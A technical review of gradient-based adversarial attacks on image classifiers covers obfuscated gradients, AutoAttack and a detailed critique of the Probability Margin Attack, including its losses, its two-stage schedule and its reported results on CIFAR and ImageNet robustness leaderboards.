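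*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that the margin was the most reliable single loss on average, although cross-entropy produced stronger attacks on some models. Using cross-entropy for one part of a PGD run and DLR for another lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points compared with the corresponding single-loss attacks.

### Obfuscated gradients

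Very large logits can arise by accident, but the three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes deny the attacker a usable gradient by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and showed how to get around it.

Some defences clean the image before classifying it, using an operation such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues call this problem shattered gradients. Their attack runs the whole defence to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. This gives a good enough direction because a cleaned image looks much like the original. Each step is less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

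Other defences alter the image or the network at random each time the network runs. A gradient from one run then reflects only that run's random choices, so following it may not help the attacker on the next run. The attacker can instead compute the gradient over many runs and follow the average.

A defence may also pass the image through a long loop, feeding the output of each round into the next. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors and tends to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Athalye and colleagues avoid needing this gradient by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

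Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The creators of all nine had claimed robustness against white-box attackers but had not proved it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks left four of these with 0% accuracy and the other three with 5%, 9% and 55%. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the method of Mądry and colleagues obfuscates gradients. Adversarial training has since become the basis of most leading models, which is one reason why stronger attacks now lower measured robustness less than they did then.

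### Pursuing the wrong class

Even with a good gradient and step size, PGD can maximise the loss without changing the model's answer. Suppose one permitted change to the cat photograph gives probabilities of 0.34 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.33 for frog. The cross-entropy loss is 1.08, but the answer is still "cat". Another change gives 0.45 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.05 for frog. The loss is only 0.80, but the model answers "dog". An attack that maximises cross-entropy would pick the first change and fail.

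The loss often doesn't show whether an attack has worked. The prediction must be right if the model gives the correct class a probability above one half, and must be wrong if that probability is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 could be right or wrong. With ImageNet's thousand classes, this uncertain range extends up to 6.91.

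Xia and colleagues observed this in practice when they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and recorded how much each attack raised the loss. Some failed attacks raised it at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the biggest increases, the probability had spread over several wrong classes, and none of them had become the most probable class. Xia and colleagues call such cases gradient traps.

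The margin avoids this trap, because it counts only the strongest wrong class. But that class may be one that can never win. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem with an input that consists of a single number. The numbers below are invented to fit their example. The attacker can change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the scores change as follows:

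dog score − cat score = −1 + 0.8·δ

frog score − cat score = −1 − 1.5·δ

The dog score never reaches the cat score, and is still 0.2 lower at δ = 1. The frog score does, and is 0.5 higher than the cat score at δ = −1. If PGD starts at a positive δ, the dog score is higher than the frog score, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and gets stuck there. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves toward δ = −1 and succeeds. Each random start succeeds half the time, so the probability that at least one of two starts succeeds is 75%.

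More restarts would soon solve this case, but other cases need many more. In a second example from Gowal and colleagues, far fewer starting points lead to the right class, so two restarts succeed only 25% of the time, and ten would still fail about 25% of the time.

Their own attack, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y. In the first example, the search targeting the dog fails, but the one targeting the frog succeeds from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues prove that this method always works if the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the permitted range. Each difference z_t − z_y is then also linear, so it has no false peaks, and if any wrong class can win, the search targeting that class will find an input where it does. The larger of two linear differences can have a separate peak at each end of the range, so a search that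 maximises it can stop at the lower peak.

They also tested the idea on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.39% of the cases where an attack could reach just one wrong class. A more robust model tends to have fewer wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD may miss more of the remaining adversarial examples and overestimate the model's robustness even more.

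Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models are nearly linear in the small region around each image. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05% and ordinary PGD to 44.51%, each using 180,000 gradient steps per image. On a more robust model the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. Adding restarts to ordinary PGD barely improved it, and MultiTargeted with a single restart per class did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Mądry and colleagues had taken the similar results of 100,000 restarts as evidence that little remained to be found. The MultiTargeted results suggest instead that the restarts shared a weakness, though it changed the measured accuracy of their network by only about half a percentage point.

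MultiTargeted's advantage disappeared on MNIST, where ordinary PGD reached 88.21% and MultiTargeted reached 88.43%. The MNIST network is much less linear around each image, so trying many starting points matters more than targeting each class.

The choice of targets can also change a comparison between models. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers to remove noise. The extra layers appeared to improve robustness under ordinary PGD, but the two networks were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

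Croce and Hein built the same idea into their DLR loss. For a target class t, they use

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

The targeted loss needs a different denominator from the plain version. If the correct class ranks first and the target ranks third, the old denominator would equal z_y − z_t, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are nine out of 999. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the plain version on 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, in one case by 12.48 points.

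### FAB and Square Attack

PGD and its variants search for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The evaluator then checks whether that change fits within ε.

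FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat. Under that assumption, the smallest change per pixel value that reaches the boundary is

distance = ( z_y − z_t ) / ‖∇ₓ( z_y − z_t )‖₁

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the cat score leads the dog score by 1.5 and the gradient entries add up to 0.25 per pixel unit, the boundary is about 6 units away, within a budget of 8. Since the real boundary is curved, FAB moves to the estimated point, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Once the model's answer is wrong, it moves back towards the original image to look for a smaller change. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the distance the same, because both parts of the fraction grow equally.

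The original FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step. That is feasible for ten classes but takes too much time and memory for a thousand, so AutoAttack uses a version that targets one class at a time.

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses only the model's scores, so a defence can't stop it by hiding or distorting gradients. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square by as much as the budget allows, runs the model, and keeps the change only if the scores have moved towards a wrong answer. The squares start out large and get smaller. When the gradient is useful, this kind of search is usually weaker than PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, it left accuracy at 53.10%, compared with 44.28% for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. But on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, it matched or beat the three gradient attacks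 in AutoAttack.

### Combining the attacks

AutoAttack runs these attacks with the same settings on every model, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. The table lists each attack and the robust accuracy of two CIFAR-10 defences from 2020 against it. The first defence is a ResNet-110 trained with a different loss in place of cross-entropy. The second uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

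| Attack | Effort per image | ResNet-110 defence | k-winners defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | – | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 steps | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | all of the above | 0.00% | 18.50% |
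| Developers' own figure | – | 31.4% | 52.4% |

The ResNet-110 defence has no robustness, but Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss breaks only about 4% of the test images. The attack fails because of the loss, not the search. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, even ordinary PGD broke all but 0.53% of the images.

The k-winners defence weakens attacks that rely on gradients. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are the largest and make the scores jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the scores nearby. FAB broke none of the images that the model had classified correctly. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 20.44% of images correctly classified, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient attack in the ensemble.

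An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so the combined robust accuracy can't be higher than the lowest individual one. It is lower whenever the attacks fail on different images. Of the 10,000 images used to test the k-winners defence, the gradient attacks broke 194 that Square Attack had missed. On another CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four.

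For many adversarially trained models, though, the combination is barely stronger than its best single attack. On one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models at the time, robust accuracy was 59.54% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR and 59.53% under AutoAttack, a difference of one image. The other attacks are included mainly because the evaluator can't know in advance which attack will fail. Over the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was never more than 11.9 points behind the best single attack. The largest gap was 58.8 points for FAB, 70.9 for Square Attack and 89.5 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

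Even the combined figure can be much too high. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.50% for the k-winners defence, but when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack again with twice as many queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy on 500 images was 8.0%. Sampling error for a sample that size is only about 2.4 points, so the 18.50% must have been several points too high. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

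### Corrections in 2020 and since

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to check 49 deterministic models (those without a random component) from recent defence papers. Most were for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with a few for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published for all but one model. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The median reduction was 3.9 points, far smaller than in the famous failures.

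The one exception was a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its developers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

The corrections changed the order of the defences as well as their scores. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy dropped from a published 66.9% to 26.93%. The older network from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which made it much more robust than the first model. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of them.

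These results describe the field in 2020. The 30-point drops in measured robustness came from defences that the developers' own attacks had largely failed to break. Developers now routinely evaluate with AutoAttack, and the figures they report from it already account for most of the drop that stronger attacks would cause.

Measured robustness still depends on the attack in the results that Xie and colleagues published for 29 leading adversarially trained models. The median gap between PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack is 3.0 points, and 27 of the models have gaps between 2.0 and 5.5 points. The gap tends to be largest on CIFAR-100. The two exceptions, both labelled "Mixing", have gaps of 6.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on ImageNet. The 2020 corrections aren't directly comparable, since they start from whatever attack each developer had chosen, but none of the recent models has a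 drop close to 89% to zero.

The step size now accounts for little of the gap. With cross-entropy loss, replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowers the robust accuracy of these 29 models by at most 0.41 points. The rest has to come from the loss, the choice of target classes and the use of several attacks. Changing the loss alone doesn't always make the attack stronger. On eight of the eleven ImageNet models, robust accuracy was higher under PGD with the plain DLR loss than under PGD with cross-entropy. On all eleven, it was lower with the probability margin loss, which Xie and colleagues introduced, than with either of the other two.

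## How does the Probability Margin Attack work, and how much does it gain?

Unlike ordinary PGD, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) uses a loss that compares two probabilities instead of the cross-entropy loss, and it runs in two stages, with a step size that shrinks during each. Xie and colleagues took the two stages from an earlier attack, Margin Decomposition, and present the loss as new. They call PMA the strongest individual attack in the literature. In their tests on 29 leading models, it did better than every rival individual attack, but never by more than 0.19 percentage points.

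### The loss and its gradient

The probability margin loss is

L = p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order as their logits, so this loss, like the logit margin z_max − z_y, is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. But the logit margin depends on only two logits, while every probability has all the logits in its denominator.

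The gradient of a probability is the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to both terms gives

∇L = p_max · ∇(log p_max) + p_y · ∇(−log p_y)

The first term contains the targeted version of cross-entropy, log p_max, and moves the image towards the most probable wrong class. The second contains the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, and moves the image away from the correct class. Without the weights p_max and p_y, the softmax denominators would cancel and the sum would be the gradient of the logit margin.

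Written out in logits, the gradient is

∇L = p_max · ∇z_max − p_y · ∇z_y + (p_y − p_max) · Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes. Take a model with four classes and logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where 5 belongs to the correct class. The table lists the weight that each loss gives to the gradient of each logit.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Logit margin |
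|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0.862 | −0.138 | −0.220 | −1 |
| Strongest wrong | 3 | 0.117 | +0.117 | +0.204 | +1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.016 | +0.016 | +0.012 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.006 | +0.006 | +0.004 | 0 |
| Value of the loss | | | 0.149 | −0.745 | −2 |

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient entry, so only the relative weights that a loss gives the classes matter. All three losses push the correct class down. Cross-entropy puts 84% of its upward push on the strongest wrong class, compared with 93% for the probability margin and 100% for the logit margin.

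The proportions change during the attack. As p_max approaches p_y, the factor (p_y − p_max) goes to zero, and so does the contribution of the other wrong classes to the gradient. In the earlier example of a gradient trap, the probabilities were 0.34 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.33 for frog. Cross-entropy pushes dog and frog up equally, so neither may ever overtake cat. If we count dog as the strongest wrong class, the probability margin puts 99% of the upward push on dog.

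The attack can therefore explore several wrong classes at first and concentrate on one near the end. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss's strength to this mixture of targeted and untargeted attack. This explanation is plausible, but their tests measure how well the loss works and don't isolate the reason.

### The two stages

Margin Decomposition comes from *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) by Ma, Huang and colleagues, and Ma and Huang later worked on PMA. The group had noticed that the logit margin can misdirect an attack even when the model's gradients are usable. Raising the wrong class's score and lowering the correct class's score may require opposite changes to the same pixel, and the term with the larger gradient then determines the direction of the change.

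In one illustration, the input is a single number that starts at 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −2 and 2. Near 0, the correct class's score falls steeply as the input rises, so the margin's gradient points towards 2, where the model still classifies the input correctly. The gradient of the wrong class's score alone points towards −2, and the model misclassifies inputs near there.

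Ma and colleagues found the same effect in real defences. On four of the CIFAR-10 models they examined, PGD broke more images when it raised only z_max than when it raised the full margin. One common cause was label smoothing, a training method that teaches the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. An undefended network trained with label smoothing kept 10.86% of images correct under PGD and none under Margin Decomposition. With adversarial training added, it kept 51.15% correct under PGD and 44.54% under Margin Decomposition.

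Margin Decomposition therefore starts by working on one term of the margin alone, and changes the term at each restart. PMA does the same with probabilities:

- in stage one of odd-numbered restarts, it raises −p_y;
- in stage one of even-numbered restarts, it raises p_max; and
- in stage two of every restart, it raises p_max − p_y.

Xie and colleagues gave stage one about 25 of the 100 steps. At step j of a stage that lasts T steps, counting from zero, the step size is

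α = ε · ( 1 + cos(π · j / T) )

For ε = 8, the step size is 16 at the start of stage one, about 8 halfway through and almost zero at the end. It then returns to 16 for stage two and shrinks again. The attack keeps the altered image with the highest loss it has found.

The jump at the start of stage two discards the image that stage one produced, although the description of the algorithm doesn't mention this. The permitted range for each pixel value is at most 16 wide, so a step of 16 takes the value to one end of the range wherever it was before. Xie and colleagues describe stage one as a good initialisation for stage two, but stage two keeps only the signs of the gradient at the image from stage one, which set the direction of its first step.

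### A single restart never alternates

In their main tests, Xie and colleagues ran PMA with a single restart, so stage one never alternates between its two terms. It raises only −p_y if restarts are numbered from 1, as in the printed algorithm, or only p_max if they are numbered from 0, as in many programs.

If the program follows the printed numbering, stage one is also not very new, because it is equivalent to PGD with cross-entropy and a shrinking step size. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, and since p_y is positive, it doesn't change PGD's steps. As tested, PMA would then be a run of cross-entropy followed by a run of the probability margin, which closely resembles the 2022 attack that switches from cross-entropy to DLR partway through a run.

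The missing alternation could matter on models with imbalanced gradients. On those models, Ma and colleagues found that raising −z_y worked about as well as cross-entropy, and both did worse than raising z_max. A single restart that begins with −p_y would therefore start in the misleading direction and leave out the term that helped. The comparison between PMA and Margin Decomposition has the same problem, because Xie and colleagues also ran Margin Decomposition with one restart.

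Xie and colleagues test restarts in their supplement, but they held the total at 100 steps, so two restarts had 50 steps each and five had 20 each. On six models, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.08 points higher with two restarts than with one, and 0.23 to 0.46 points higher with five. The shorter runs probably explain much of this increase, so the results can't settle whether alternation helps. A test with 100 steps per restart would show whether it does.

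### Results on 29 models

Xie and colleagues tested the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the top eight CIFAR-100 models and the top eleven ImageNet models. The table summarises three comparisons calculated from their published robust accuracies. Each cell gives the range across models in percentage points, with the median in brackets.

| Dataset | New loss: reduction compared with the best older loss | PMA: reduction compared with the best rival attack | PMA's figure minus AutoAttack's |
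|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 to 0.75 (0.19) | 0.03 to 0.16 (0.08) | −0.03 to 0.37 (0.04) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 to 0.88 (0.46) | 0.01 to 0.11 (0.07) | 0.06 to 0.31 (0.14) |
| ImageNet | 0.59 to 1.56 (1.36) | 0.04 to 0.19 (0.13) | 0.08 to 0.34 (0.10) |

The first comparison keeps plain PGD and changes only the loss. The probability margin gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every model. The gain was largest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten. An evaluator who uses plain PGD on ImageNet models would benefit from switching to the probability margin.

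The gain is smaller when the comparison is with complete attacks. The alternating attack from 2022, which uses only older losses, left a lower robust accuracy than plain PGD with the new loss on 28 of the 29 models. PMA is stronger than the alternating attack, but its median lead over the best competing attack on each model is 0.08 percentage points, or eight images in 10,000.

Much of PMA's strength comes from its two-stage procedure. Using the new loss in that procedure instead of in plain PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.52 to 1.06 points. Within the procedure, replacing Margin Decomposition's logit margin with PMA's probability margin lowered it by a median of only 0.09 points. The reduction was larger on six of the models, between 0.38 and 0.55 points. Five of these are ImageNet models trained by the same research group.

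Xie and colleagues report that PMA's largest lead over its rivals is 0.22 points, on an ImageNet model called ConvNeXt-S+CS. But their figures for that model, 49.93% for the best rival and 49.74% for PMA, give a lead of 0.19 points. A few other reported differences also don't match the figures beside them, but none of these discrepancies changes the order of the attacks.

Both attacks are run on the same images, so sampling error hardly affects the comparison. The random start could still change a result by a few images, and Xie and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so a lead of four images on one model is weak evidence. The lead on all 29 models is much stronger evidence, because random variation would probably have put a rival attack ahead on some of them.

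PMA also came close to AutoAttack, which is a very good result for a single attack of 100 steps. Robust accuracy was lower under PMA than under AutoAttack for two CIFAR-10 models and equal for a third, although Xie and colleagues count all three as wins for PMA. For the other 26 models, it was higher under PMA, by at most 0.37 points.

The two largest shortfalls were on the models labelled "Mixing", which blend classifiers to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On the CIFAR-10 version, PMA measured 68.43%, compared with 67.07% for the combination of 17 attacks, so PMA's attack gap on that model is at least 1.36 points.

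PMA could fall further short of AutoAttack on models trained in unusual ways than it did on the 29 leaderboard models. It uses the same procedure as Margin Decomposition, which Ma and colleagues tested on 17 older defences. Margin Decomposition was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on several ordinary adversarially trained models, but on Adv-Interp, which uses label smoothing, it measured 45.07% robust accuracy and AutoAttack measured 36.46%. Xie and colleagues didn't test PMA on Adv-Interp.

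### An earlier attack with the same loss

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues had already used the difference p_max − p_y as an attack loss in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020). Xie and colleagues don't cite that paper's attack, GAMA, or compare their own with it.

GAMA adds a second term to the loss, the squared distance between the model's probabilities for the original image and for the altered one. The weight of this term starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps. During those steps, the attack favours classes whose probabilities have already changed a lot, much like momentum. GAMA also starts each pixel value at a randomly chosen end of its permitted range. Its step size starts at 2ε, like PMA's, but drops by a factor of ten after step 60 and again after step 85.

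Sriramanan and colleagues tested each ingredient on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. These are the robust accuracies after one run of 100 steps:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| PGD, logit margin | 54.19% |
| PGD, probability margin | 53.94% |
| PGD, probability margin and distance term | 53.73% |
| GAMA | 53.29% |
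| AutoAttack | 53.18% |

The probability margin did 0.25 points better than the logit margin here. The gain is similar to those Xie and colleagues later found on CIFAR-10, and comes from a different research group and model. This is good evidence that the loss works on adversarially trained networks in general, not just on the 29 models in the later study.

It is much less clear that PMA improves on GAMA. On twelve defended CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy under GAMA ranged from 0.01 points below AutoAttack's to 0.73 points above it. PMA falls short of AutoAttack by less, but it was tested on different models, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. Until someone runs both attacks on the same models, the claim that PMA is the strongest individual attack applies only to the attacks it was compared with.

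### Other rivals

The minimum-margin attack of 2022, also missing from the comparison, ranks the wrong classes by probability. It targets the most probable one first, moves to the next only if that fails, and skips the least probable classes. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* reports results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the running time. PMA has a very similar advantage over AutoAttack, so it would be useful to test the minimum-margin attack beside PMA too.

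Output diversification first moves the image so that the model's logits spread out in varied directions, then runs PGD from there. Ma and colleagues ran it with five restarts on their 17 defences, and it was weaker than Margin Decomposition, leaving robust accuracy between 1.0 and 6.4 points higher. Since PMA was stronger than Margin Decomposition on all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, output diversification would probably not have been the attack closest to PMA in strength.

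Yu and Xu published the MIFPE loss in 2023 to reduce the effect of rounding errors on attack gradients. Xie and colleagues ran it with PGD, and its results were within 0.53 points of PMA's on 28 of the models. On the ImageNet version of Mixing, robust accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 58.65% under PMA.

The supplement also compares PMA with Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) and Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) on seven CIFAR-10 models, allowing each attack 100 steps. PMA did best on all seven, but the A3 and ACG figures for WRN-70-16 were probably copied from another row by mistake. They are the same as those for Mixing, a quite different network (71.27% and 69.39%). They would put ACG 3.4 points behind PMA on WRN-70-16, while on every other model, including Mixing, it is 0.9 to 1.0 points behind. Without the WRN-70-16 row, PMA leads A3 by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

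The limit of 100 steps may also have put A3 at a disadvantage. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes the attack, which learns good starting directions from the model under attack and stops attacking images that look too hard, so that it can spend its steps on others. The paper reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods in all cases, with a tenth of their iterations on average. AutoAttack uses thousands of steps per image, so a tenth is still several hundred. The comparison with PMA fairly tests what each attack achieves in 100 steps, but it doesn't contradict A3's own results.

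### How sensitive is PMA to its settings?

Xie and colleagues varied several settings on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. Changing the length of stage one between 15 and 30 steps shifted the results by at most 0.07 points on any model, and by at most 0.04 points on the ImageNet models. Even a difference as small as 0.07 points can remove nearly all of PMA's lead, as in the earlier example of RWRN-70-16.

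With 35 steps, the figure for the ImageNet model ViT-B+CS jumps from 52.86% to 54.43%. This looks like another copying error, because 54.43% also appears directly below it for Swin-B, where it fits the rest of the row. The jump therefore isn't good evidence that a longer first stage ruins the attack.

The loss can also give the two probabilities different weights, as β · p_max − p_y. For PMA, any β between 0.75 and 1.25 gave a robust accuracy within 0.10 points of the standard setting. Plain PGD did slightly better with β = 0.75 than with β = 1 on five of the six models, by up to 0.13 points. These differences are small enough that an evaluator can safely leave β at 1.

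Replacing the sign-based steps with the Adam optimiser made PMA much weaker. Robust accuracy rose by about four points on the three CIFAR-10 models, and from about 54.4% to 61.04% on Swin-B. The supplement describes the probability margin loss as consistently superior with Adam too, but its figures contradict this. The alternating attack from 2022 produced the lowest robust accuracy on all six models, and PMA produced the highest of the eight attacks on Swin-B. The loss and the two stages evidently work well with sign-based steps, but not necessarily with other ways of updating the image.

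### Very confident models

Very large logits should weaken the probability margin much as they weaken cross-entropy. This is a deduction from the formula, since Xie and colleagues don't discuss it and no published test measures PMA on a model with extremely large logits.

If the logits in the worked example are multiplied by 10, they become 50, 30, 10 and 0. The probability of the strongest wrong class falls from 0.117 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. In a standard implementation, the weight on the correct class then becomes zero, so the attack is still directed at raising the wrong class's logit but no longer at lowering the correct one's.

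If we multiply the original logits by 100 instead, the whole gradient vanishes, as it did for cross-entropy in the earlier cat example. Stage one does not avoid this problem, because −p_y and p_max both depend on the same probabilities.

We have good evidence that this mechanism can defeat an attack, though it comes from other losses. The model from Atzmon and colleagues is one example. An older one is defensive distillation, a training method that once looked like a strong defence. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that it makes the inputs to the softmax very large, which causes an unmodified attack to fail. After they shrank those inputs and made two other small changes, the attack made the model misclassify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a class they had chosen, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Later attack papers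 trace the logit margin loss to their next study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in which they searched systematically for attacks that would defeat this defence.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to cause the problem by itself. Sriramanan and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with GAMA, and its accuracy fell from 92.30% to zero. But seven steps of PGD with cross-entropy also reduced it to zero, so this network was easy to break, and the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

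Xie and colleagues ran a slightly better test on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, which they don't describe as adversarially trained. CLIP picked the right caption out of 32 for 73.74% of the unaltered images. With a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 26.22% under PGD with cross-entropy, 21.32% under the best rival attacks and 21.16% under PMA. The probability margin therefore works on at least one model outside the main group.

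The results on the Mixing models are weak evidence for the opposite. The new loss had its smallest advantage over the logit margin on the CIFAR-10 version, at 0.03 points. On the ImageNet version the advantage was 0.59 points, compared with at least 1.34 on the other ten ImageNet models. Cross-entropy also did worst compared with AutoAttack on these two models. Very large logits would produce this pattern, but so would other features of a blended classifier.

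An evaluator can check for the problem with little computation by dividing the logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, and running PMA again. If robust accuracy then falls sharply, the original figure was too high. Running a logit-based attack alongside PMA also helps. The PMA+ ensemble in effect does this, because it includes targeted Auto-PGD, which normally uses the logit-based DLR loss.

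### Use since publication

Recent robustness research still relies on AutoAttack. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists it with RobustBench and the minimum-margin attack among the methods that made evaluation more reliable or reduced the computation it requires. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only three of AutoAttack's four attacks, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the test set. The margin of error with that many images is nearly two points, so PMA's lead of about a tenth of a point over other individual attacks would not be visible. But a single attack that comes close to the full AutoAttack in 100 steps could be very useful to researchers who lack the compute for the whole ensemble.

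## Which set of attacks gives the tightest estimate?

PMA alone comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on the leaderboard models, but evaluators who want the most accurate estimate still combine several attacks. Xie and colleagues built two suites around PMA. Other researchers have used a program to choose the attacks, or measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes.

### The usual rule

If two suites attack the same model on the same images, the suite that leaves the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value, because attacks can only overestimate robustness. This holds only if every adversarial example is valid, meaning that the altered image stays within the perturbation budget and the model misclassifies it when run normally. A programming error that lets a few values exceed the budget would make a suite look stronger than it is.

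Attack suites also have to be compared on the same images. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, ran one suite on five ImageNet models, using both the 5,000-image RobustBench subset and all 50,000 validation images. The two results for each model differed by 0.15 to 0.45 points. These differences are within sampling error, but they are larger than most differences between good suites.

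### Complementary attacks

A weak attack can improve a suite more than a strong one. In this invented example, a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack:

| Attack | Steps per image | Images broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 50 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 100 | 6, 7, 8 |

Attack A is the strongest and leaves a robust accuracy of 40%. Adding B changes nothing, because A already breaks the five images that B breaks. C is the weakest of the three, but it breaks images 7 and 8, which A does not, so adding it to A lowers robust accuracy to 20%.

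Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired PMA with each of 16 other attacks. On the CIFAR-10 model labelled "Mixing", Margin Decomposition is almost as strong as PMA (68.59% robust accuracy against 68.43%), yet adding it to PMA breaks only 17 more images out of 10,000. On its own, PGD with the DLR loss breaks 96 fewer images than Margin Decomposition, but adding it to PMA breaks 39 more than PMA alone. FAB is weaker still, at 70.23%, and adding it breaks 27 more. Margin Decomposition uses the same two-stage procedure as PMA, which probably explains why the two fail on many of the same images.

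On all ten CIFAR-10 models, the best partner for PMA was a targeted version of Auto-PGD. Xie and colleagues suggest that its search directions differ most from PMA's. But targeted Auto-PGD takes 900 steps per image, while the untargeted partners took 100, so some of its advantage may come from the extra steps. Comparing it with nine restarts of an untargeted attack would show how much.

### PMA+ and the 17-attack cascade

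PMA+ consists of PMA and targeted Auto-PGD. Xie and colleagues tried three losses for targeted Auto-PGD, and the published PMA+ figures match those for the DLR version on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 models and differ by one image on each of the other two. AutoAttack also includes the DLR version, so comparing PMA+ with AutoAttack tests whether adding PMA to that attack gives a tighter estimate than adding AutoAttack's other three attacks combined.

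The second suite is a cascade that starts with PMA and adds the 16 other attacks in turn. The table gives the range of differences across models. It leaves out image counts for ImageNet, where the size of the test set is uncertain.

| Comparison | Models | Difference (points) | Images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMA+ below AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 2 to 15 |
| PMA+ below AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 2 to 9 |
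| PMA+ below AutoAttack, ImageNet | 11 | 0.03 to 0.09 | – |
| 17 attacks below AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.07 to 0.99 | 7 to 99 |
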